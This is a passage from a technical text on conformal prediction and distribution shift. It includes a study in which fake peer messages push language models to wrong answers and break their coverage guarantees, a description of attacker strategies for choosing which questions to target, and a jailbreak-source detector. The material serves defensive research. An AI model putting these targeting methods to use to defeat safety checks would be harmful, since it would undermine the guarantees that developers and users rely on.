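The 90 percent in the proof is an average over everything random in the procedure, including the 99 calibration examples. A company, however, calibrates once and then uses the threshold it got. If the examples are i.i.d. and scores do not tie, the coverage of that one threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For $n=99$ these are 90 and 10, the mean is 90 percent, and the variance is

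$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}=\frac{0.09}{101},$$

which gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About one calibration sample in 17 produces a threshold that covers less than 85 percent of future messages. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

A company may want 95 percent confidence that its own threshold covers at least 90 percent of future messages. With 99 examples, it must then use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which makes the sets larger. This confidence claim is the same kind as a Clopper-Pearson limit, and it also requires i.i.d. examples. Exchangeable examples are not enough, for the same reason as in the two-attack-kit example.

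Full conformal prediction avoids setting aside calibration data by refitting the model for every possible answer to the new input. It has the same average guarantee, but its coverage can vary far more from one training set to the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which coverage drops to zero in a share of training sets close to $\alpha$, so at a 90 percent target nearly one developer in ten would get prediction sets that are always wrong. The average guarantee allows this, although they describe the score as highly degenerate and a developer is unlikely to encounter it in practice.

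### Averaging over inputs

Coverage is also an average over inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor predicting how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95 percent of older patients. If attacks are rare, a mail filter could reach 90 percent coverage and still be wrong about every attack.

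A guarantee of 90 percent coverage for each individual input would be better, but no useful method can provide one for every distribution when inputs practically never repeat. For numerical predictions, any method with such a guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. For any input $x$ and any answer $y$, we can change the distribution slightly so that a draw is the pair $(x,y)$ with a tiny probability $\epsilon$. Under the changed distribution, the correct answer at $x$ is always $y$, so the method must include $y$ in its set for $x$ at least 90 percent of the time. But a sample of $n$ examples contains the added pair with probability at most $n\epsilon$, and otherwise it looks like a sample from the original distribution. The method must therefore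 include $y$ under the original distribution with probability at least $0.9-n\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as we like, that probability is at least 90 percent.

Since $y$ was arbitrary, the same holds for every possible answer. For any question with four options, the sets would contain at least 3.6 options on average. A method that ignored the data and returned all four options 90 percent of the time and none otherwise would do equally well.

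Barber and colleagues' own theorem concerns a weaker goal, 95 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5 percent coverage overall. The misses are then 0.5 percent of all cases, and even if they all fall in one such subgroup, they are at most 5 percent of it. The theorem shows that no method produces sets that are essentially smaller than those from this approach or a randomised variant of it.

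A developer can achieve the target coverage within groups named in advance. The mail filter could use one threshold for known suppliers, calculated only from suppliers' messages, and another for strangers. The rank argument then applies within each group, but each group needs enough calibration examples of its own. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this to overlapping groups, such as "strangers" and "messages with attachments". Coverage in each group is at least the target, and the excess is at most the number of groups divided by the product of $n+1$ and the group's share of inputs. With ten groups and 9,999 calibration examples, the excess is at most 1 percentage point for a group that makes up a tenth of messages.

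Gibbs and colleagues also show that coverage at every individual input is equivalent to exact coverage under every reweighting of the inputs. The ordinary guarantee holds only for the mix of inputs in the calibration data. If strangers' messages are harder to classify and become more common, the filter's coverage falls, even though no individual message has changed.

### Calibrated alone and used among peers

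A model's scores can also change while the inputs stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied this in systems where language models read one another's answers. They calibrated models that answered questions alone, then tested the same models after adding messages from invented peers.

The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The multiple-choice questions came from the public collections ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Each option's score was one minus the probability the model gave it, and the target was 90 percent coverage. In the test, each question came with six one-line messages from named peers, all giving the same wrong answer.

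Coverage was 90.0 percent when the models answered alone and 73.9 percent when the peers agreed on a wrong answer. It rose to about 94 percent when the peers disagreed with one another or agreed on the correct answer. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8 percent when the peers agreed on a wrong answer.

In the main experiment, the four models shared one loose threshold, which kept any option with a probability of at least 0.04 percent. Llama seemed unaffected by wrong peers under this threshold, with 99.3 percent coverage. When Hu and Su gave each model its own threshold, coverage with wrong peers was 61 percent for Qwen, 72 for Llama, 74 for Mistral and 90 for Gemma. Three of the four models missed the target, and average coverage was still about 74 percent, so the shared threshold had not caused the fall. At a 95 percent target, separate thresholds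 restored most of the lost coverage, with about 90 percent for Qwen and 88 for Mistral.

A model's confidence when it answers alone does not predict how well it will resist pressure from peers. When answering alone, Gemma and Qwen gave the correct option similar average probabilities, 75 and 77 percent. Pressure from peers lowered the probability by 15 percentage points for Gemma and 75 for Qwen. Hu and Su recommend that developers test candidate models with invented peers and count how often the models change their answers. Ranking six models by this count matched their ranking by coverage under pressure fairly well, but six models are too few to set a safe limit for the count.

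### How scores cross the threshold

Hu and Su explain the mechanism with made-up numbers. Suppose the calibrated threshold keeps options with a probability of at least 42 percent. The model alone gives the correct option a probability of 55 percent, so the set includes it. When the peers' messages are added, the model gives the correct option 25 percent and the peers' option 70 percent. The set then contains only the wrong answer, and its small size makes the system look certain.

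Let $s_0$ be the score of the correct answer when the model answers alone and $s_1$ its score with peers. The loss of coverage is

$$\Pr[s_0\le\hat q<s_1]-\Pr[s_1\le\hat q<s_0],$$

the share of cases that peers push out of the set minus the share they bring in. In one run, 19.8 percent of cases left and 3.2 percent entered, for a net loss of 16.6 points. The formula is simple bookkeeping and holds for any change in scores. It also explains why a large change can be harmless. With the threshold at 0.58, a score that rises from 0.10 to 0.50 costs no coverage, while one that rises from 0.57 to 0.59 does.

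The peers' answers invalidate step 3 of the coverage proof. The calibration scores come from a model working alone, but the new score comes from a model that has read six wrong answers, so it is more likely to rank near the top. The guarantee requires exchangeable scores, and this can fail even when the questions are exchangeable, because the scores also depend on whatever else the model reads.

Conformal prediction is usually described as "distribution-free", which can hide this condition. Barber and colleagues' definition requires coverage to reach the target for every distribution $P$, when the calibration examples and the new example all come from $P$. The distribution can have any shape, but it must be the same during calibration and in use.

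### Attacking a tenth of the questions

To find which questions were worst affected, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the average as a single system. In this part, one of the six peers also had a title such as "committee chair", which made little difference. The table groups the questions by the probability the system assigned to the correct answer before the peers appeared.

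| Questions, from least to most confident | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| 10–20% (targeted group) | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| 20–40% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| 40–70% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| 70–100% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| All questions | 90.1% | 75.7% |

Even without peers, coverage averages 90 percent but is near-perfect on most questions and only 13 percent on the hardest tenth. With peers, that tenth has little coverage left to lose. The next-hardest tenth loses the most, falling from 87 to 47 percent, because the threshold only barely admits its correct answers. These figures are rough, since the group contains only about 30 of the run's 300 questions, but the fall is still much larger than chance would explain in a group of that size.

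A company that expected 90 percent and measured 76 percent overall would know that something was wrong, although Hu and Su describe the 76 percent as a reassuring number that hides the fall to 47. Their other experiment, in which an attacker adds peers to only a tenth of the questions, is better evidence of a hidden failure.

An attacker cannot use the groups in the table, because finding them requires the correct answers. Hu and Su therefore tried three attackers who did not have the answers:

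- An attacker who first queried the system without peers, then attacked the tenth of the questions on which it was least confident, reduced coverage on those questions from 92.2 to 51.9 percent.
- An attacker who saw only the prediction sets, and attacked the questions with the largest ones, reduced coverage by 37.9 points.
- An attacker who never contacted the system, and ranked the questions by the confidence of a different model, reduced coverage by 36.4 points.

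Attacking a random tenth cost only 14.3 points.

A 40-point loss of coverage on a tenth of the questions lowers overall coverage by only 4 points. In the experiment, overall coverage fell from 90.1 to 86.0 percent. Ordinary variation can produce the same result, since about one in ten sets of 99 calibration examples gives coverage of 86 percent or less without any attack. The company would also need to find out the correct answers to measure coverage in use.

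The lost coverage matters most when a system acts on its sets without asking anyone. Hu and Su tested a published safety rule that lets a system act alone when the set contains one answer and has it ask a person otherwise. For the mail assistant, acting could mean paying an invoice. On 12.1 percent of the questions where the peers had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For models used alone, the rate was 28.7 percent with the small Qwen model and 71.4 percent with a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

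### Repairs and their costs

Weighted conformal prediction, the standard correction for a known change in the mix of inputs, cannot help here. It weights each calibration question by its probability in use divided by its probability during calibration. The questions did not change, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. Even a defender who knew which questions the attacker would choose could not improve the weights, because they depend only on the question and the attack is not part of it.

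If a defender treats the peers' messages as part of the input, this becomes a change in the mix of inputs, and the weights depend on how probable each set of messages is in use. Hu and Su point out that there is no fixed probability to estimate, because the attacker chooses the messages and can change them after seeing the defender's estimate. Robust conformal prediction and online recalibration do not need these weights, but they rest on other assumptions.

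Calibrating on questions that already include the misleading peers restores coverage to 90.0 percent overall and 83.9 percent in the targeted group. It does so by making the sets larger, from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1, as the lowest probability that passes the threshold falls from 10.3 to 0.9 percent. Under the safety rule, the system acts alone on 3.6 percent of questions, compared with 44.6 percent under the original calibration and without peers.

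Hu and Su argue that defenders can use this repair only if they know in advance which questions the attacker will choose. This claim seems too strong, because a company could apply the looser threshold to every question. It would then have to send many more questions to a person, including ones that nobody attacked. The repair would also cover only peers like those used in calibration, and an attacker who wrote more persuasive messages could push the scores past the new threshold.

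### How far the result extends

Hu and Su's results come from multiple-choice questions, where a model can give a probability to every option. A mail assistant that writes free text would need a different score, and the size of the effect there is unknown. The researchers also inserted the peers' messages as text, and they leave an attack on a complete working system to future work.

The results hold for one scoring rule. Hu and Su also tried adaptive prediction sets, a rule that adds options in order of probability until their total probability is large enough. Coverage in the targeted group hardly changed, but the sets contained nearly all four options on average, so the correct answer had little chance of being left out. The experiment doesn't show whether another rule could maintain coverage despite the peers and still give informative sets.

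All the models were open models from 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters. Gemma's overall coverage did not fall. The largest model's coverage under pressure, with its own threshold, was 63 percent, lower than that of any of the four smaller models except Qwen, so its greater size did not protect it.

Closed models may have the same weakness. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) measured how often dissenting agents in a group conversation conformed to the others. Even when the prompt neither described the group's opinion nor told the agents to fit in, the conformity rate was 70.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.1 percent for GPT-4o. These rates make the same failure plausible in closed models, but they do not measure its size because conformity in conversation is not coverage.

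## Extending a guarantee to a known or limited shift

Hu and Su's attacker could rewrite the peers' messages at any time, so the defender had no fixed distribution to correct for. Many shifts are milder. A company may know that strangers will soon send half of its mail instead of a fifth, or may at least be confident that its mail changes slowly. It can then extend a guarantee beyond the distribution it tested, but only by assuming something about how the inputs have changed, or by how much.

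### Two bounds that each need one number

Let $D$ be the distribution behind the test, as before, and let $D'$ be the distribution of inputs in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any set $A$ of inputs:

$$d_{TV}(D,D')=\sup_A\,|D(A)-D'(A)|.$$

A system's failure set is one such set, so

$$R_{D'}(f)\ \le\ R_D(f)+d_{TV}(D,D').$$

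Suppose 5 percent of the attacks the mail assistant meets in use are in a language the test left out, and the rest follow $D$. The distance is then at most 5 percentage points, and the limit of 0.99 percent after 300 clean trials rises to about 6 percent. Testing more messages in the old languages would lower the 0.99 percent but not the 5 points added for the new language.

In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) apply the same bound to conformal prediction, where a distance of 5 points lowers coverage by at most 5 points. They say estimating the distance is impractical without access to the densities of the two distributions, so a company usually has to assume a value.

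A different bound uses a ratio. If no input is more than $B$ times as common in use as in the test, then for a failure set $F$

$$R_{D'}(f)=\sum_{x\in F}D'(x)\ \le\ B\sum_{x\in F}D(x)=B\,R_D(f).$$

Suppose $D$ covers 20 families of attack in equal shares, and a criminal sends messages from only one of them. Those messages are 20 times as common as in the test, so $B=20$ and the limit rises from 0.99 percent to about 20 percent. The new limit holds whichever family the criminal picks, as long as the messages within that family keep their relative frequencies. Adding the total variation distance of 95 points to the original limit would give a useless limit of 96 percent. To promise a limit of 1 percent in use with $B=20$, the tester needs a limit of 0.05 percent under $D$, which takes 5,990 clean trials instead of 299.

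No finite $B$ covers an attack family that has zero probability under the test distribution $D$. The total variation bound still works if the new family makes up a small share of attacks, and a company can combine it with the bound based on $B$. If at most a share $\eta$ of inputs in use are more than $B$ times as common as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $B\,R_D(f)+\eta$. With $B=5$ and $\eta=3$ percent, the limit rises from 0.99 percent to about 8 percent. The 300 test messages provide no evidence for these values of $B$ and $\eta$.

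### Reweighting the calibration examples

Both bounds assume the worst case, in which the inputs that became more common are the ones on which the system fails. A company that knows the likelihood ratio $w(x)=D'(x)/D(x)$ for every input does not have to assume this. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses this ratio to correct conformal prediction. The correction assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer given the input does not. An increase in mail from strangers can be a covariate shift, but a company policy that newly forbids a kind of message is not, because it changes the correct label for those messages.

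The ordinary coverage proof gives the new example the same chance of taking each rank. To see how a shift changes this, suppose someone shows us all $n+1$ examples without saying which one is new. The probability that it is example $i$ is proportional to

$$D'(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}D(x_j)\;=\;w(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1}D(x_j).$$

The probabilities of the answers cancel because they are the same in both settings, which is where the proof uses covariate shift. The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so example $i$ is the new one with probability

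$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}w(x_j)}.$$

Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration score the weight $p_i$ instead of $1/(n+1)$. It sorts the scores, adds up their weights until the total reaches the target, such as 90 percent, and uses the score at that point as the threshold.

Suppose a company calibrates its mail filter on 80 messages from suppliers and 19 from strangers, when strangers send 20 percent of its mail, but strangers will send 50 percent when the filter is in use. The ratio is then $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for a supplier's message and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for a stranger's. If the new message comes from a stranger, the ratios for the 99 calibration messages and the new one add up to 100, so each supplier's score gets 0.625 percent of the total weight and each stranger's gets 2.5 percent. If strangers' messages are harder to classify, the added weight on their high scores raises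 the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets.

Unequal weights also waste data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which comes to 63 for these 99 messages. In the extreme case, a new message is so much more common in use than in calibration that its own weight exceeds 10 percent. The calibration scores can then never add up to 90 percent, and the method keeps every answer. If the 99 calibration messages each have a ratio of 1, this happens once the new message's ratio exceeds 11.

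Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They fitted a simple model that predicts the noise from five features, such as the angle of the wing, and calibrated it for 90 percent coverage. They created a shift by resampling the test data so that some values of two features became more common. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, average coverage was 90.2 percent without the shift and 82.2 percent with it. Weighting with the true ratios restored it to 90.8 percent. The weighted coverage varied more from split to split than coverage without a shift, and the increase was about what would be expected from the smaller effective sample size.

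In practice a company doesn't know the true ratios, but it can estimate them without labels by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs collected in use. If the classifier gives input $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from use, then $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ estimates $w(x)$ up to a constant, which cancels in the weights. In the wing experiment, estimated ratios gave 91.0 percent coverage with either of two types of classifier.

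That experiment was a favourable test because it had only five features and the shift was built in exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes. The other classifier was sometimes certain that an input came from deployment, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 99 percent. The coverage guarantee requires the true ratios, and estimated ratios can fail for deployed safety classifiers.

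### Giving recent examples more weight

Often a company knows only that last week's mail resembles today's more than last year's does. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show how to use this kind of knowledge. The developer gives calibration example $i$ a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, without looking at the data, and the new example has weight 1. Coverage then falls short of the target by at most

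$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Here $Z$ is the whole sequence of examples, ending with the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with example $i$ and the new one swapped. If the examples are exchangeable, every distance is zero and coverage reaches the target for any weights. If they are independent but come from different distributions, each $d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example.

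The formula holds for any data, but a developer can't calculate its value without knowing the distances. The new assumption is therefore that heavily weighted examples resemble the new one. Barber and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a developer needs only a rough idea of how the data change.

A natural choice is $w_i=\rho^{\,a}$, where $a$ is the example's age in messages and $\rho$ is slightly below 1. If the distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ with each message, the loss of coverage is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho=0.99$ and a drift of 0.01 percentage points per message, that is 2 points. If the distribution changed abruptly $k$ messages ago, perhaps because all suppliers switched to new invoicing software, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. For $\rho=0.99$, this bound is 100 points immediately after the change, which guarantees no coverage, and falls to 37 points after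 100 messages and 5 points after 300.

A smaller $\rho$ recovers faster but uses less data. Even with $\rho=0.99$, an archive of any length has an effective size of only about 200 messages. If every weight is zero, the formula gives no loss, but the prediction sets contain every possible answer.

Barber and colleagues tested the weighted method with $\rho=0.99$ on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999. They used prices and demand in two states to predict how much power the states exchanged, with 3,444 observations in time order and a coverage target of 90 percent. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 percent, with a long stretch of poor coverage in the middle of the period, when the exchanges were harder to predict. The weighted method covered 89.0 percent. When the researchers also fitted the prediction model mainly to recent data, coverage was 89.3 percent and the intervals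 were narrower than those of the ordinary method. They then shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, and ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9 percent, so the order of the data had caused the loss of coverage.

The electricity records supplied the correct answer soon after each prediction. A mail filter would need someone to keep labelling recent messages.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, treat all these methods as ways to assign each example a probability of being the new one, given the examples without their order. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every example the same probability, Tibshirani and colleagues use the likelihood ratio, and Barber and colleagues use fixed weights and bound the resulting error. According to the overview, none of these extensions is reliable when the shift is unknown and may be large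 and sudden.

### When correct labels may have changed

Reweighting by likelihood ratio assumes that correct answers stay the same. A bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 shows what happens without that assumption. It applies to a rule $h$, such as a filter, from a class of rules $\mathcal H$, and needs two quantities:

- $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, counting the error rate in the old setting plus the error rate in the new one, that any single rule in $\mathcal H$ achieves. Call that rule $h^*$.
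- $d_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference between the two settings in how often two rules from $\mathcal H$ disagree.

The proof has three steps. Here $D$ and $D'$ are distributions of inputs together with their correct labels.

1. In the new setting, $h$ can err only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree, so $R_{D'}(h)\le R_{D'}(h^*)+\Pr_{D'}[h\ne h^*]$.
2. The two rules disagree at most $d_{\mathcal H}$ more often in the new setting than in the old one, so $\Pr_{D'}[h\ne h^*]\le\Pr_D[h\ne h^*]+d_{\mathcal H}$.
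3. In the old setting, they disagree only where at least one of them errs, so $\Pr_D[h\ne h^*]\le R_D(h)+R_D(h^*)$.

Adding these up gives

$$R_{D'}(h)\ \le\ R_D(h)+d_{\mathcal H}+\lambda .$$

A developer can estimate $d_{\mathcal H}$ from unlabelled inputs, because checking whether two rules disagree does not require knowing which is right. The distance $d_{\mathcal H}$ is never larger than the total variation distance between the two input distributions and can be much smaller. But $\lambda$ includes errors in the new setting, so estimating it requires labels from that setting.

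Suppose the company's mail stays the same but a new policy reverses the correct label for a tenth of it. The unlabelled messages look the same as before, so $d_{\mathcal H}$ is zero. Any rule must be wrong about each of the relabelled messages under one policy or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 10 percent. A filter that was perfect under the old policy is now wrong about a tenth of the mail, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal this.

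### Certifying a rule or declining to

Even with enough unlabelled data, calculating $d_{\mathcal H}$ may take too long. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, report that all known algorithms for it take exponential time, even for simple classes of rules. They propose a different kind of guarantee, in which a learning algorithm may decline. It receives labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one, and either returns a rule or rejects the task. It must meet two conditions:

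- If it returns a rule, that rule's error rate in the new setting is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$.
- If the inputs have not changed at all, it returns a rule with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The first condition holds for any new inputs, provided that some rule in the class labels every example correctly in both settings. If no rule does, the guaranteed error becomes $\varepsilon$ plus a multiple of $\lambda$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid a term of that order. The second condition lets the algorithm reject any shift, even a harmless one, so a company also needs a plan for handling rejections.

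One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of the features. It checks whether all moments up to some degree $k$ are about the same in both settings, and rejects if they are not. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled examples and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close in the old setting are also close in the new one. The method works for classes whose rules lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close on average.

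Another algorithm suits halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. After enough training, the remaining uncertainty about the weights affects only inputs near the boundary. The algorithm counts how many new inputs fall there and accepts if there are few. This works when the boundary passes through the origin. For other halfspaces, the researchers combine it with moment matching.

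The table shows the time the task takes for different classes, where $d$ is the number of features.

| Class of rules | Inputs in the old setting | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Normal and similar distributions | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces, if one is always right | Normal | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Intersections of $\ell$ halfspaces | Normal, or random bits | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
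| Decision trees of size $s$ | Random bits | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Convex sets | Normal | At least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ |
| Monotone functions | Random bits | At least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ |

Allowing the learner to decline does not help enough for convex sets and monotone functions (functions that never switch from yes to no when a feature increases). Ordinary learning without a shift takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps for a fixed $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps for 100 features, compared with $10^{30}$ for a learner that must also certify its rule on new inputs. Some of the positive results are also impractical. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent for intersections of halfspaces is already in the thousands for $\ell=2$, even ignoring constants.

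None of these classes contains a language model. A linear classifier on a model's internal activations is a halfspace, but the developer would have to show that the activations follow one of the distributions in the table. The certificate also covers only inputs from the same distribution as the unlabelled sample, so it does not cover an attacker who changes tactics after certification.

### Learning weights from unlabelled data

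Correia and Louizos also use unlabelled inputs, but for conformal prediction and without restricting the class of models. A classifier scores every possible answer, so the correct answer's score lies between the lowest and the highest, even when the correct answer is unknown. They use these two extremes to bound how far the scores have moved, then choose weights for the calibration examples that minimize this bound.

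This range is usually wide. A second version therefore replaces the extremes with the scores of two guessed answers, one drawn from the model's probabilities and one uniformly at random. It assumes that correct answers typically score higher than the model's guesses and lower than the random guesses. Correia and Louizos found this true in most cases but cannot guarantee it.

They tested both versions on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur or other damage, using 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled damaged ones. The table shows the results for the heaviest damage, with a target of 90 percent and 1,000 possible labels.

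| Correction | Coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 3 |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 48.2% | 29 |
| Learned weights, lowest and highest scores | 74.7% | 151 |
| Learned weights, guessed answers | 84.0% | 266 |
| Best achievable with labels from the new setting | 89.7% | 339 |

Estimated likelihood ratios worked well with the five features of the wing data but recovered less than a third of the lost coverage here. The learned weights recovered much more, but they produced sets of 266 labels, which are too large to be much help in identifying what a photograph shows. The model recognises badly damaged images so poorly that even the best correction needs sets of 339 labels.

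No version guarantees 90 percent coverage. The bound limits the average loss over all possible targets, so the loss at one particular target can be larger. Minimising a loose bound also may not bring the loss close to zero. With the lightest damage, the guessed-answer version overshot to 94.8 percent coverage and used 29 labels per set when 11 would have been enough. Correia and Louizos therefore advise checking for a shift before correcting for one.

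### Detecting jailbreaks from an unseen source

When an attack family is missing from the calibration data, a company may at least be able to notice its arrival. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose an alarm for this. They define a source as an attack method applied to a particular model, and their detector, Persist-3, works in four steps:

1. For each known source, calculate what share of its calibration prompts look at least as unusual for that source as the new prompt does. The detector measures this on the model's internal activations. A small share is evidence against that source.
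2. Average the evidence against each source (minus the logarithm of the share) over the last ten prompts.
3. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that best explains the recent prompts.
4. Raise an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

The third step keeps the alarm from sounding every time attackers switch from one known method to another. Each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts, so earlier sources soon stop affecting later ones.

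The detection guarantee assumes that the new source lasts at least 12 prompts, that its prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and that the average evidence against every known source exceeds the threshold. If $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which it does so, $K$ is the number of known sources and $n$ is the number of calibration prompts for each, the probability of an alarm on a given decision is at least

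$$1-3K\exp\!\left(-\frac{20\,\Delta^2}{(\ln(n+1))^2}\right).$$

The guarantee is useful only if the margin is large. With ten known sources, 99 calibration prompts each and a threshold of 2.39, close to one the researchers used, the margin $\Delta$ can't exceed 2.2. At that maximum, the guaranteed probability is 71 percent. Below a margin of about 1.9, the formula guarantees nothing. If a source persists, the detector gets more chances, and at the maximum margin the guaranteed probability passes 99 percent within 60 prompts.

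Qian and colleagues tested the detector on 11 attack methods and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating one method at a time as unseen. Each stream contained 500 prompts from known sources followed by 500 from the unseen one. Persist-3 detected 45.8 percent of the switches. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8 percent but has no comparable detection guarantee. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source.

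The misses show how often the separation assumption fails. Across the 11 methods, the measured margin correlated with the detection rate at 0.98, so the detector mostly missed methods that resembled a known one. If a new source produces the same evidence as a known source, no detector using that evidence can tell them apart, however long the stream is. The streams also contained only attacks, whereas a mail assistant would first have to separate attacks from ordinary mail.

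An alarm does not extend the old guarantee to the new source, but it can trigger a stricter review of every later prompt. In a replay of recorded attacks, adding this review to one existing filter raised the share of attacks stopped from 30.4 percent to 37.4 percent with Persist-3 and to 40.0 percent with the variant. These increases assume that the review always prevents the harmful response. To restore coverage, the company has to collect and label fresh calibration examples from the new source. It can then keep every answer that is typical of at least one source. Qian and colleagues prove that this is enough to cover each source, including the new one, but they have not tested it in practice. The proof also requires future attacks to be exchangeable with the new calibration examples, which they are not when an attacker revises each prompt after seeing the last one fail.

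## Extending a guarantee to inputs an attacker chooses

A guarantee can cover an attacker who keeps revising prompts if it holds for every input the attacker can send, because then nobody has to predict which one the attacker will choose. Some such guarantees hold only when the attacker makes limited changes to an ordinary input. Others hold for any input but allow the system to decline to answer.

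### Adding noise to an image

Most guarantees that limit the attacker's changes concern images, because the distance between two images is easy to define. An image is a list of colour values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The usual distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. In a small image of 32 by 32 pixels, a distance limit of 0.25 lets the attacker change every colour value by about one step. Nobody would notice this change, but it can fool a classifier.

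Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, protects any classifier against changes up to some distance. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a noisy copy of image $x$ gets the label "cat" with probability $p$, and an attacker moves the image a distance $r$ to $\tilde x$. The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from this:

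1. Consider every classifier that labels a noisy copy of $x$ "cat" with probability $p$.
2. Noise can carry a copy to any point $z$. How much likelier $z$ is as a copy of $\tilde x$ than as a copy of $x$ depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction from $x$ to $\tilde x$.
3. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, and labels "cat" only the points on the side away from $\tilde x$. For the label to have probability $p$ around $x$, the boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ beyond $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
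4. The attacker's move brings the image $r$ closer to the boundary, so a noisy copy of $\tilde x$ gets the label with probability $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$. For any other classifier the probability is at least this high.

"Cat" remains the majority label as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.64. The defender has to estimate $p$, however. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 95 percent lower limit on $p$ is 99.7 percent and the radius is 1.37. If all of 10,000 copies got the same label, the radius would rise only to 1.72. More noise also extends the radius, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier images.

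The estimate of $p$ assumes independent draws, as does the limit from 300 clean trials. Here the draws are noise from the defender's random-number generator, so the attacker cannot affect whether they are independent.

### Enlarging the prediction set

A label that is guaranteed not to change within the radius can still be wrong. Robust conformal prediction adds a guarantee about how often the prediction set contains the correct answer. It keeps an answer in the set if at least one input within distance $r$ of the received input would give that answer a low enough score. The original input is within that distance, so if its ordinary prediction set contains the correct answer, the robust set for the changed input does too. The ordinary rank argument applies to the original input, so a coverage target of 90 percent holds under every permitted change.

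*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) combines this idea with smoothing. The method sets a score cutoff so that, for 90 percent of clean images, the correct label passes in at least 60 percent of noisy copies. By the formula in step 4, an attacker can reduce that 60 percent to no less than 23 percent when $r=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.25$. The method therefore keeps every label that passes in at least 23 percent of copies, with a correction for estimating these shares from a limited number of copies.

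The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, with a 90 percent target and 2,000 noisy copies of each image. Each cell gives the average number of labels per set, followed by the measured coverage.

| Radius | $\sigma=0.12$ | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.5 (94.6%) | 1.9 (94.4%) | 2.5 (94.2%) |
| 0.25 | 2.5 (98.6%) | 2.5 (97.2%) | 3.0 (96.6%) |
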